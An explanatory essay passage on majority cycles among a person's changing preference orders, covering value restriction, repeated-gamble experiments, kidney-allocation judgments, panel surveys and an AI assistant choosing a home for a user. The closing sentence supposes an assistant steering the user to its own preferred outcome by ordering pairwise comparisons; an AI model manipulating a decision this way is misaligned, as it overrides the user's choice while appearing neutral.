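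An easy way to see that the two conditions agree comes from Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*. The six orders of three options fall into two groups of rotations: SDQ, DQS and QSD in one, and SQD, QDS and DSQ in the other. To contain no three rotated orders, a set must lack at least one order from each group. There are nine ways to pick one missing order from each, and every one of them is a value restriction:

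| | SQD missing | QDS missing | DSQ missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SDQ missing** | S never first | D never second | Q never last |
| **DQS missing** | Q never second | S never last | D never first |
| **QSD missing** | D never last | Q never first | S never second |

The match is exact because fixing one option's place leaves two possible orders, which always belong to different groups. For example, S is first only in SDQ and SQD.

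Next, suppose the majorities cycle, with S beating D, D beating Q and Q beating S. The person prefers S to D more than half of the time and D to Q more than half of the time, so these two periods must overlap, and during the overlap the order is SDQ. In the same way, the majorities for D over Q and Q over S overlap in DQS, and those for Q over S and S over D overlap in QSD. A cycle in this direction therefore requires all three orders.

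With more than three options, it is enough to check every set of three for a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle until only three options are left.

Conversely, suppose the set does contain three rotated orders. If the person spends a third of the time in each, the majorities form a cycle. The cycle remains if other orders in the set fill less than a quarter of the life and the rotated orders divide the rest equally, because each majority still covers more than two thirds of three quarters of the life, which is half.

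The theorem also brings single-crossing preferences under Sen's condition, since they never include three rotated orders.

If S beats D and D beats Q, but Q and S tie, the overlaps still exist, because a share above one half and a share of exactly one half must have some time in common. All three rotated orders must therefore occur, so if any of these orders is missing, the strict wins are transitive. Sen's theorem also allows a slice to be indifferent between two options. Elsholtz and List explain that both options then count as holding both places. For example, if the smoker on holiday likes smoking on and cutting down equally and quitting least, S and D are each first and second in that slice.

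### How many orders a person may hold

Value restriction can allow more orders than either of its special cases, single-peakedness and single-crossing. With four options, a person can hold up to nine different orders under value restriction, eight if they must be single-peaked and seven if they must be single-crossing. With eight options, the limits are 224, 128 and 29. In *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026) used a supercomputer to find larger sets of orders that rule out cycles than were previously known for nine or more options, but the exact maximum is known only up to eight options.

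Even 224 orders are only one in 180 of the 40,320 ways to rank eight options. The fraction shrinks as options are added, so someone who considers many options has to change their mind in a fairly regular way to be safe from cycles.

Someone who has held five different orders of three options, or ten of four, exceeds the maximum and so can't have value-restricted preferences. Someone who has held fewer can still fail the test, as the smoker does with three.

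### Possible cycles and actual ones

When the restriction fails, whether a cycle occurs depends on each slice's share of the time. If the smoker's addicted slice had 55%, the moderate slice 20% and the all-or-nothing slice 25%, the three orders would still break the restriction, but the addicted slice's preference would win every comparison.

In *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015) observe that real elections almost never satisfy any of these restrictions, usually because a few voters have unusual preferences. Yet Elkind and colleagues cite several empirical studies suggesting that majority cycles in elections are rare. Failing the restrictions is therefore weak evidence of a cycle among thousands of voters. It is probably stronger evidence of a cycle in a person with three long phases, who has too few other slices to outvote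 the rotated orders.

Elsholtz and List call a condition *simple* if it depends only on which orders occur, not on how many voters hold each. They suggest that Sen's is the most general simple condition that rules out cycles, so that no less demanding simple condition could close the gap. The theorem on rotated orders supports this, because any looser simple condition would allow three rotated orders, which produce a cycle when voters are split among them in certain proportions.

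The restriction is useful when part of the life is still to come, since someone who knows all the shares can count the majorities directly. Suppose a person has smoked for 20 years, spending 12 in the addicted state, 5 in the moderate state and 3 in the all-or-nothing state. The majority order is SDQ, with a majority of at least 60% in every comparison. If they then spend 2.5 years in the moderate state and 7.5 in the all-or-nothing state, the shares over the 30 years are 40%, 25% and 35%, and the majorities form the cycle in the table.

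If the moderate slice had ranked the options QDS, no future shares of the same three orders could have produced a cycle. The person could also have added SQD or DSQ, but not both, without making a cycle possible. Only DQS would have broken the restriction by itself. The restriction guarantees only that a majority order exists, and that order could still have changed. Over the 30 years it would have gone from SDQ to QSD.

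The person still has to predict which orders they will hold, but this is sometimes much easier than predicting how long they will hold each one. A smoker may have no idea how often they will relapse and still be sure that cutting down will never be their ideal, which is enough to rule out a cycle.

### Testing a record of orders

To test a record for value restriction, one notes which of the six orders of each set of three options appear in its slices. The record fails if all three orders of either rotation group appear for any set. With eight options there are 56 sets of three, so a record of 20 slices needs 1,120 checks. The work grows in proportion to m³n for m options and n slices.

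The narrower conditions are faster to test. A program can test for single-peakedness by building the line from the outside in. An option that some slice ranks last must go at one end, so the record is not single-peaked if three different options are ranked last. Otherwise the program places the outermost options and continues with the rest, taking a number of steps proportional to mn. The smoker's orders SDQ, QDS and QSD fail at the first step, although they are value-restricted.

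Collecting the orders is harder than testing them. In *Within-Day Dynamics of Self-Efficacy and Smoking Attitudes*, Rebar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that people's motivation to quit and their decisions to smoke vary throughout the day. They use ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer questions repeatedly during their everyday lives. Researchers could use the same method to collect full rankings, and each order's share would be the fraction of moments at which the person gave it.

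Rare orders can go undetected. If a person holds an order 2% of the time, 30 questions at random moments will miss it in about 55% of cases. Yet a cycle can depend on an order held for one year in fifty, as in an earlier example. If the questions miss that order, the record will show only two orders and appear to rule out a cycle.

### How far a record is from the restriction

When a record fails a restriction, Bredereck and colleagues measure how close it came to passing by the smallest number of voters, or of options, that must be left out for the rest to satisfy it. Most versions of the problem of finding this number are *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the record's size. The table combines their results with the running times that Elkind and colleagues report.

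| Restriction | Testing a record | Fewest slices to leave out | Fewest options to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | mn | NP-complete | m³n |
| Single-crossing | nm log m | n³m² | NP-complete |
| Value-restricted | m³n | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Single-peakedness depends on a line of options and single-crossing on a sequence of slices, and it is easy to find the options that don't fit on the line or the slices that don't fit in the sequence. Value restriction provides no such order to search along.

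The problem is hard because one slice can take part in many conflicts. Suppose every point in a network is a slice, and each link between two points has three options of its own, a, b and c. The slices at the two ends of a link rank its options cab and bca, and all other slices rank them abc. Every link then produces three rotated orders, and the smallest remedy is normally to leave out one of the two end slices. Finding the fewest slices to leave out therefore means finding the fewest points that touch every link, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

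A quick method removes at most three times as many slices as necessary. Whenever three slices rank some three options in rotated orders, it removes all three slices, and any solution has to remove at least one of them.

For one person the difficulty is often only theoretical. A life divided into 20 slices has about a million subsets, and a computer can try them all. A record of 84 nightly rankings of many options has far too many subsets for that, so it would need a more efficient search or the approximate method.

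With three options, no search is needed, even when counting shares of time instead of slices. Ruling out a cycle means leaving out one order from each rotation group, so the least time one can leave out is the smallest share in the first group plus the smallest share in the second. For the smoker this is 25% plus zero, which means dropping the moderate slice. The majority order is then SDQ, and the person keeps smoking. Dropping the addicted slice would also remove the cycle, but it would leave out 40% of the time, and the majority order would be QSD, which puts quitting first. The distance measures how much time must be left out to get a consistent majority, but that is not a reason to leave out the moderate slice rather than the addicted one.

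## Repeated choices between gambles

The closest thing to a complete record of one person's preferences comes from laboratory experiments in which people choose between the same options many times. The best known is the psychologist Amos Tversky's "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969). Tversky paired five gambles in all ten possible ways and showed each pair 20 times, with other choices in between to keep people from remembering their earlier answers. Regenwetter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same chances of winning and the prizes converted to 2007 dollars.

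| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Neighbouring gambles differ so little in their chances of winning that some people may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chances between a and e is harder to ignore, so they might prefer e to a, making their preferences cyclic.

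Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. This amounts to a majority vote with moments as the voters, except that each moment votes on only one pair of gambles. He tested eight people, picked from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices. He concluded from their majority choices that people can have circular preferences, the same inference Jim drew about his adviser.

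### Disagreement, circularity and error

A circular majority has three possible explanations. The person may switch between consistent orders that disagree, as Jim's adviser does. They may have circular preferences at a single time, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Or they may have one consistent order, or no preference at all, and produce the circle through errors such as misreading a gamble or pressing the wrong button. Only the first is a cycle among time-slices, because a slice must have a complete order to vote.

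In a long record, errors alone are an unlikely explanation. Suppose someone prefers a to b for a share p of the time and picks the wrong gamble with probability e. The proportion of the time that they choose a is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is less than one half, this is above one half exactly when p is. Errors of this kind move every majority closer to 50% but don't reverse any, so they can't turn a consistent majority order into a cycle.

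Twenty choices per pair is a small sample, though. Someone who doesn't care which of the five gambles they get might choose at random. Leaving ties aside, the majorities for the ten pairs can then come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. Only 120 of these are transitive, so 88% contain a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that some of Tversky's gambles were similar enough to make indifference plausible. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with a more accurate statistical test and found that only one of the violations he reported was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of their reanalysis.

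### Could consistent orders have produced the choices?

Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether some mixture of consistent orders could have produced the choices. They used the triangle inequality, which limits how strong circular majorities can be when every choice comes from a consistent order. Five gambles give 20 such inequalities. Small samples can violate these inequalities by chance, so the test estimates how likely the observed violations would be if the person's underlying choice probabilities satisfied all 20.

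They applied this test to Tversky's data, to more than 20 other studies, and to a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices and played one of them for real money or a gift certificate. The table gives the main results, with a significance level of 5%.

| Data | Sets of choices | Outside the limits | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's selected participants | 8 | 6 | 1 |
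| Earlier studies, pooled across people | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| New experiment, Tversky's gambles | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| New experiment, equal average winnings | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| New experiment, gift certificates | 18 | 6 | 0 |

Apart from Tversky's selected group, these failure rates are no higher than chance alone would produce. The researchers concluded that there is little evidence of circular preferences. Majorities may still cycle often, since the choices of Jim's adviser would also pass the test. The 107 pooled sets also provide little evidence about individuals, since their votes come from different people.

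One of the 18 students produced both significant results, each with a probability below 1%. If all the students had consistent orders and their choices were independent, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that any of them would fall below 1% in two of the three sets, so this student may have had circular preferences.

Birnbaum points to the other participant, who chose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over a 80%. This is a majority cycle of the kind Tversky predicted. If the choices came from a mixture of consistent orders, the four percentages could total at most 300%, but they total 335%. This could still be chance, since the test gives a probability of 9%.

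Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, applied voting theory more directly to individuals. They pointed out that researchers who treat a person's most frequent choice as their true preference may run into Condorcet's paradox. They looked in repeated laboratory choices for Condorcet cycles and for disagreements between majority voting and the Borda count, which can occur without a cycle. For example, if someone holds the ranking abc 60% of the time and bca 40% of the time, a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%. But b has the highest Borda score because it is never last and is first 40% of the time.

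### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for circular preferences is weak, but he rejects the method used to show it. He argues that totals for each pair can hide inconsistency, and he also objects to the test's assumption that a person draws a new preference order at random from their mixture of orders for each choice. He thinks people keep the same preferences through a block of questions and make occasional errors.

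To check this, he compared each student's 20 rounds of choices. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds that were further apart agreed less, with a median correlation of −0.58. If each choice were a fresh draw, the distance between rounds would not matter, and a result this lopsided would have a probability of only 0.4%. The students' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment. This supports the idea of slices, since it suggests that states of mind last for a while.

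Drift need not produce a majority cycle. Birnbaum illustrates drift with a formula in which one number sets how much weight a person gives to the chance of winning. As that number falls, the person's ranking of the five gambles changes from edcba to dceba, then to bcade, and finally to abcde. No two gambles change places more than once, so these preferences are single-crossing, which rules out a majority cycle.

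Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the method in *Reply*, reporting that the students' choices pass an established test of independence and that Birnbaum's tests have an unknown false-alarm rate. But according to Birnbaum's rejoinder, *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, they conceded that tests based on totals misdiagnose some of his hypothetical examples.

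Regenwetter and colleagues had argued that adding errors to the model would only reduce the number of violations further. Errors can explain some violations. Suppose a person always has the order abc but chooses wrongly between a and b 10% of the time, between b and c 10% of the time, and between a and c 30% of the time. Their choices then match those of Bob's adviser. But this answers only part of Birnbaum's objection, because the totals can satisfy every inequality even when some states of mind are circular.

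### A circle that the totals miss

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave students four sets of three gambles in 30 short sessions within two hours. Each session included every choice twice. If someone's preferences don't change within a session, any difference between the two answers must be an error. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who contradicts themselves 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%.

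After Birnbaum excluded two students who seemed to answer almost at random, 22 remained. For 20 of them, the most common pattern of preferences was consistent. But 14 showed evidence of changing their preferences during the experiment, and seven had circular preferences at least part of the time.

One of the seven students began with mostly consistent orders. After 21 sessions this student switched to a circular pattern in all four sets, and followed it without exception in the last eight sessions. Yet the totals over all sessions satisfied the triangle inequality in every set. In the first set, the student chose X over Y 45% of the time, Y over Z every time, and Z over X 33% of the time, so the majority order was YXZ. A majority vote over the two hours therefore gives a consistent order, even though the student's choices were circular by the end.

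### Slow and fast choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, look at how long people take to choose. People who are close to indifferent make more errors and also take longer. Someone who prefers x to y should therefore choose y only occasionally, and slowly. The researchers infer a preference for x if, for every time limit t,

p(x, y) F(x, y)(t) ≥ p(y, x) F(y, x)(t).

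Here p(x, y) is the proportion of trials in which the person chooses x over y, and F(x, y)(t) is the fraction of those choices made within time t. The condition requires x to be ahead among the fastest choices and to stay at least level with y as slower ones are added. If every comparison in a majority cycle meets this condition, they conclude that the preferences themselves are circular.

The test can also distinguish circular preferences from slices that are each consistent but disagree with one another. Within a consistent slice, the advantages of a over b, b over c, and c over a must add up to zero. Their averages over all slices must then also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. So for at least one pair in the cycle, the minority's preferences must be strong enough to match or outweigh the majority's, and the minority's choices should be fast.

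Jim's adviser, for example, chooses the library over the alumni centre only on Wednesdays, when the library is the nearest of the three places and the alumni centre is the furthest. She should find this choice easy. Someone with a circular preference would choose the library only by mistake, and would therefore choose slowly.

This reasoning assumes that stronger preferences speed up choices in the same way in every slice. If Jim's adviser always took the same time to decide, each majority choice would lead by two to one at every time limit, and the test would wrongly classify her preferences as circular. Practice could also distort the results, since people tend to get faster, which may make their later preferences look stronger than they are. The researchers found no significant difference between the first and second halves of sessions in how often the test revealed circular preferences,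 but this is only partly reassuring.

They applied the test to two existing datasets. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner.

| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles in which the majorities were circular | 21% | 15% |
| Possible cycles in which the test revealed every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Of those, cycles with circular preferences | 19% | 14% |
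| Majority cycles that the test attributed to circular preferences | 19% | 40% |

The 19% and 14% in the third row therefore cover only cases in which the test revealed every preference. Most majority cycles remained undecided. One person chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of cases, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 one in 60%. The last comparison failed the test, so this cycle could have any of the three explanations. Another person's cycle, with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, passed the test on all three comparisons.

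### Which data can tell the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different predictions. To tell them apart, the most useful record would include choices between every pair of gambles within a short time, a repeat of each choice soon afterwards, and response times.

| Data | Consistent slices that disagree | Circular preferences | One order with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, asked close together | A consistent order, which changes over time | The same circle each time | One order with occasional exceptions |
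| The same pair, asked twice within minutes | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | Different answers at a rate set by the errors |
| The same pair, asked much later | Often a different answer | Mostly the same answer | No more differences than within minutes |
| Choices against the majority | Fast for at least one pair | Slow | Slow |
| Majorities in a long record | May cycle | Cycle | Don't cycle |

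A person can also combine these, as the student who switched to a circular pattern did. Birnbaum notes that only the totals for each pair survive from Tversky's experiment, so most of these checks can no longer be run on its data.

Researchers have therefore seen many majority cycles in one person's choices, but it is harder to find one that clearly came from slices that were each consistent but disagreed with one another. Neither Birnbaum's experiment nor the response-time study identifies such a cycle. The experiments also cover only an hour or a few hours of choices about small prizes, and a person's slices may disagree much more over weeks or years.

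### When criteria are the voters

People can also have circular preferences at a single moment if they decide by majority vote among their criteria, as in Gaertner's example of the engineer. In 1954, Kenneth May, who had proved the theorem on majority rule with two options, asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The first was better than the second on two of the three criteria, as was the second than the third and the third than the first. Seventeen students made circular choices, all in the direction that a majority of the criteria favored.

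With gambles, the possible outcomes can take the place of criteria. Butler and Blavatskyy (2020) developed a theory in which people choose the gamble that is more likely to pay more than the other. In one of Birnbaum's sets, the prize depends on whether a marble drawn from an urn is red, white or blue, with each colour equally likely.

| Marble | X pays | Y pays | Z pays | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
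| Red | $15 | $10 | $27 | ZXY |
| White | $15 | $10 | $5 | XYZ |
| Blue | $3 | $10 | $5 | YZX |

The colours rank the gambles in rotated orders, so X probably pays more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X. One of Birnbaum's 22 students followed this circle almost throughout the experiment, with an estimated 95% of true preferences matching it. From an earlier study of 100 people by Butler and Pogrebna, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of preference patterns matched the theory and 18% were circular in the opposite direction, which the theory can't explain. Regret could cause the opposite pattern if people give extra weight to the largest prizes they might miss.

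A person who votes by criteria can weigh them all together, as Liza can with her reasons. They might notice, for instance, that Z's $27 matters more than its narrow lead over X on a blue marble. If they reach a consistent order, the person at that moment can vote as a time-slice.

### How often electorates cycle

Majority cycles are much rarer in real electorates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) derived voters' preference orders from their ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, using surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 lacked one, and that cycle disappears after weighting the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. In four elections, a cycle occurred among options below the winner.

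Barbaro and Kurella suggest that a few political divisions, or even one, shape most voters' preferences and so prevent cycles. The higher rates in the laboratory are a poor guide to how often someone's preferences about careers or homes would cycle, because the researchers deliberately chose gambles that were nearly equal in value or likely to produce circular choices.

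## Kidney allocation judgments over five sessions

Majorities can't cycle if a person's priorities shift along a straight line, but they can if the path bends through several values. The gamble experiments were too short to show which kind of path people follow, so researchers have to question the same people over longer periods. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) with decisions about who should receive a kidney, to find out whether an AI system could learn someone's moral preferences from choices made on a single day.

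Participants saw two hypothetical patients at a time and chose which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, their number of dependent children, their time on the waiting list and their convictions for violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Of these, 132 completed all five, which took them a little over eight days.

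Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest, one patient was better on seven of the eight features, while in the two hardest each patient was better on four.

### Changed answers

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. Someone with fixed preferences who by mistake picked the patient they didn't prefer at the same rate would produce the same figures, so the figures don't show that people's preferences changed.

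Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are more than random noise because they were more common when the person found the comparison difficult, weighed many features or took a long time to answer. But people also make more mistakes and answer more slowly when the options are close, which is the assumption behind the response-time test for gambles. Fixed preferences with occasional errors would therefore also fit these patterns.

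The design could have separated errors from changes in judgment. As in Birnbaum's experiment with gambles, if a person answers the same question differently within one session, at least one answer is probably a mistake, and any extra disagreement between sessions would suggest that the person's judgment changed. But the researchers combined repeats within and between sessions in a single score, so their figures don't separate errors from changes.

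### Changed priorities

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to every feature. They then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

This is better evidence of change than the 6–20%. Mistakes cause disagreement between any two sessions, but they should cause as much when the sessions are two days apart as when they are eight. The effect is small, however. The gap in time accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in agreement. The longest gaps also come only from people who stayed for all five sessions, who may differ from the rest.

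Keswani and colleagues then split the participants near the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how well the models of successive sessions agreed.

| Answers | Models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began by using more features |
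| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little; they used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features, and the weights moved a great deal |

A median split puts about half of any group on each side, so these sizes don't show how many people are unstable in absolute terms. But 300 of the 404 people were stable on both measures or unstable on both, so the two kinds of instability tend to occur together.

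The researchers also trained a small neural network on each person's answers. Its average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group of 153 than for the group of 147. In three of four tests with networks trained on a single session, errors for the 153 rose significantly with the number of later questions. Careless answers would make a person hard to predict, but not increasingly hard, so some of these people's priorities probably drifted.

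### What the weights reveal about cycles

The repeated comparisons can't by themselves reveal a majority cycle. They involve twelve different patients, and a cycle requires comparing at least three patients with one another. The weights are more useful because they rank any set of patients in every session.

Suppose a person cares about life years gained, dependants and waiting time, in that order, with weights given as percentages. Patient A is one point ahead of patient B on life years, B is two points ahead on dependants, and both have waited equally long. The table shows four possible cases over three sessions.

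| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Choices | Could three patients cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady shift | 60, 20, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 40, 40, 20 | A, B, B | No |
| Shift and return | 60, 20, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | A, B, A | No |
| Bend | 60, 20, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 20, 30 | A, B, A | Yes |
| No change, one mistake | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | A, B, A | No |

A choice that flips and flips back could therefore come from weights that shift and return along one line, weights that follow a bent path through several values, or a slip. Other comparisons help to tell these apart. If patient C is one point ahead of patient D on life years but two points behind on waiting time, a person who returns to their old weights chooses C every time, while a person whose weights follow a bent path chooses C, C and then D. A slip usually affects one comparison, but a change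 of weights affects every comparison that depends on them.

The researchers measured how far the weights moved by adding up the squared distances between each session's weights and the next, which gives 0.04 for the steady shift, the return and the bend alike. This total can never fall, so its rise over the sessions among the 153 people, with a correlation of 0.74, is partly a result of how it is calculated. The measure shows that their weights moved a lot, but not whether they kept moving in one direction.

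The growing reliance on one feature that the researchers found in 196 people may not make majority voting cycle. If the favourite feature takes weight from all the others in proportion, the weights might go from 40, 30, 30 to 60, 20, 20 and then to 80, 10, 10, following a straight line. If people drop the other features one at a time, the weights might go from 40, 30, 30 to 70, 30, 0 and then to 100, 0, 0, following a path that bends. The published averages are consistent with both patterns.

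If the weights from three sessions don't lie exactly on one line, a cycle is possible for some patients. One can then choose the features of three patients to give them any scores in each session, including scores that produce the rotated orders. However, the person may have to see these patients as almost equally deserving. Weights estimated from 60 answers always contain some error, so they will almost never lie exactly on a line, even if the person's real priorities do.

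Errors can therefore create a cycle even when the person's view never changes. Suppose someone always gives life years, dependants and waiting time equal weight. On these criteria, in that order, patient a scores 2, 0 and 1, patient b scores 1, 2 and 0, and patient c scores 0, 1 and 2, so the person is indifferent between all three. If the model wrongly estimates the weights as 40, 30, 30 in the first session, 30, 40, 30 in the second and 30, 30, 40 in the third, the resulting rankings are abc, bca and cab, and majority voting among the sessions cycles. Pooling the answers from all three sessions before estimating the weights would bring the estimates closer to equal.

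### Changes of mind that last for years

Sociologists have studied the difference between lasting change and fluctuation over much longer periods. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions that the same American adults answered three times over four years in the General Social Survey. They compared two accounts of how people answer. In the first, each answer starts from the previous one, so changes persist. In the second, a person has a settled tendency and departs from it only temporarily.

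The third answer separates the two accounts. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they are temporary, the first two answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here φ is one half if all change is temporary and rises towards 1 as more of the change lasts, while β measures how predictable the answers are overall.

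One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes were temporary, about 129 of these people should have repeated their new answer in the third survey. Someone who wavers around a settled tendency is as likely to answer yes and then no as no and then yes, so after a change, the third answer should match the second answer half the time.

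In fact 147 people kept the new answer, 18 more than the expected 129. Kiley and Vaisey treat this excess, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The number of people who changed for good is probably about twice as large, because the expected 129 already includes half of them. That is still only about 37 people, or 1.6%.

About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. Among the clearest lasting changes were those in opinions on gay rights, which were changing quickly in public debate at the time, and in party affiliation and churchgoing, which other people and institutions help to keep in place. On some questions, such as political outlook, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

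Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked the result with a method that uses all three answers equally. They applied it to 536 datasets, each covering one question in one group of respondents. A settled tendency fitted better in 71% of the datasets and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that a changed survey answer will not be permanent.

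Longer surveys show more lasting change, but not much. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Philipp Lersch used surveys that followed some people for decades and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. He argued that such change remains possible after the early formative years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, analysed 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and found that the average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55–70% of the variation in answers, fluctuation for 22–37% and lasting change for 3–8%. The fluctuation includes mistakes as well as real but short-lived changes of mind.

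### Why the long surveys leave the shape open

These results suggest that most changes of mind don't last, but they don't show that the lasting ones follow a straight line. Edelmann and colleagues assume that each person's answer to each question rises or falls at a constant rate. This means they also assume that a person's attitudes together follow a straight path, which would rule out a cycle.

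They acknowledge that the model counts a lasting change as fluctuation if the person later returns to their earlier view. This would happen to the person who moved from pay to family to public service, because their weight on family rises and then falls. Kiley and Vaisey's method similarly can't distinguish a person who really changes their mind between each survey and the next from one who answers carelessly.

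Comparing younger and older people today can't show how one person's values change over a lifetime either. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed the same 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found clear differences in values between generations, so a thirty-year-old may never come to share the values of today's seventy-year-olds.

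### Changes around an event

A single event can also shift several preferences at once. For *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI assistants keep up with users' changing preferences, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

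The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events they analysed, 17.5% met this criterion. Lowering the required move to one point raises the figure to 70%.

Li and colleagues report no comparable rate for people whose lives stayed the same, so some of the 17.5% may be ordinary fluctuation. Some of the planned events were cancelled or postponed, and the ratings around those could show how much people's answers change anyway. The participants also rated the same preferences in later surveys, which could show whether the changes lasted. The sample is narrow, since almost everyone was under 40 and 139 of the 160 worked in data annotation or AI training.

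If the changes are real, they look more like jumps than gradual drift. One jump gives a person two outlooks, which can't produce a cycle. A cycle becomes possible if a later event changes other preferences, for example if a promotion makes someone care more about money and an illness then makes them care more about time with friends.

### Which changes should count as slices

Noise should not count as a time-slice, because a slip of attention doesn't express a preference that anyone would want served. As with the gambles, random errors in a long record of single choices don't reverse any majority. They are riskier when each session is treated as a slice with its own full ranking, because a spurious ranking can complete a set of rotated orders and so remove the guarantee against cycles. If the person likes the options almost equally, the spurious ranking can produce a cycle.

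A sensible rule is to give an outlook a separate vote only if the person's answers agree within a session and remain similar on several later occasions, and otherwise to pool the sessions into a single slice. With only two surveys, one can't tell a lasting change from a temporary one, so a new outlook needs at least a third survey before it counts. However, the rule will sometimes merge a short but real phase with the periods around it, even though such a phase can determine whether there is a cycle.

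Even when a change is genuine and lasts, a person's choices often don't reveal whether it should count in the vote. Keswani and colleagues give two explanations, which predict the same choices, for people who came to rely on fewer features. These people may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers.

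The researchers therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons. This would help, but people don't always describe their own choices accurately. Among those who completed all five sessions, the people with the most stable answers gave accounts that differed most from the weights estimated from their choices. They relied on only a few features but reported that several others had mattered.

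## An assistant choosing a home for a user whose slices cycle

Suppose an AI assistant has decided which of a user's expected changes of mind count as separate slices, and must now commit the user to one home for the next 40 years. The options are a city flat (a), a village house (b) and a move abroad (c). The user ranks them abc today, and the assistant expects three other rankings to follow.

| Order | Years | Share | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
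|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 14 | 35% | a | b | a |
| bca | 12 | 30% | b | b | c |
| cab | 10 | 25% | a | c | c |
| bac | 4 | 10% | b | b | a |
| Majority | 40 | | a, 60% | b, 75% | c, 55% |

The flat beats the village house, the village house beats the move abroad, and the move abroad beats the flat. The user will hold all three rotated orders, so no domain restriction rules out a cycle, and these shares produce one.

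### Following the majorities

The simplest assistant would compare two homes, keep the winner and compare it with the remaining one.

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat or village house | Flat | Flat or abroad | Abroad, by 55% |
| Village house or abroad | Village house | Village house or flat | Flat, by 60% |
| Abroad or flat | Abroad | Abroad or village house | Village house, by 75% |

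The home left out of the first comparison always wins. If the user and the assistant spend weeks comparing the flat with the house and only then consider emigrating, the user emigrates. This can happen without anyone intending it, but an assistant with its own preference could get any result it liked by leaving that option out of the first comparison.

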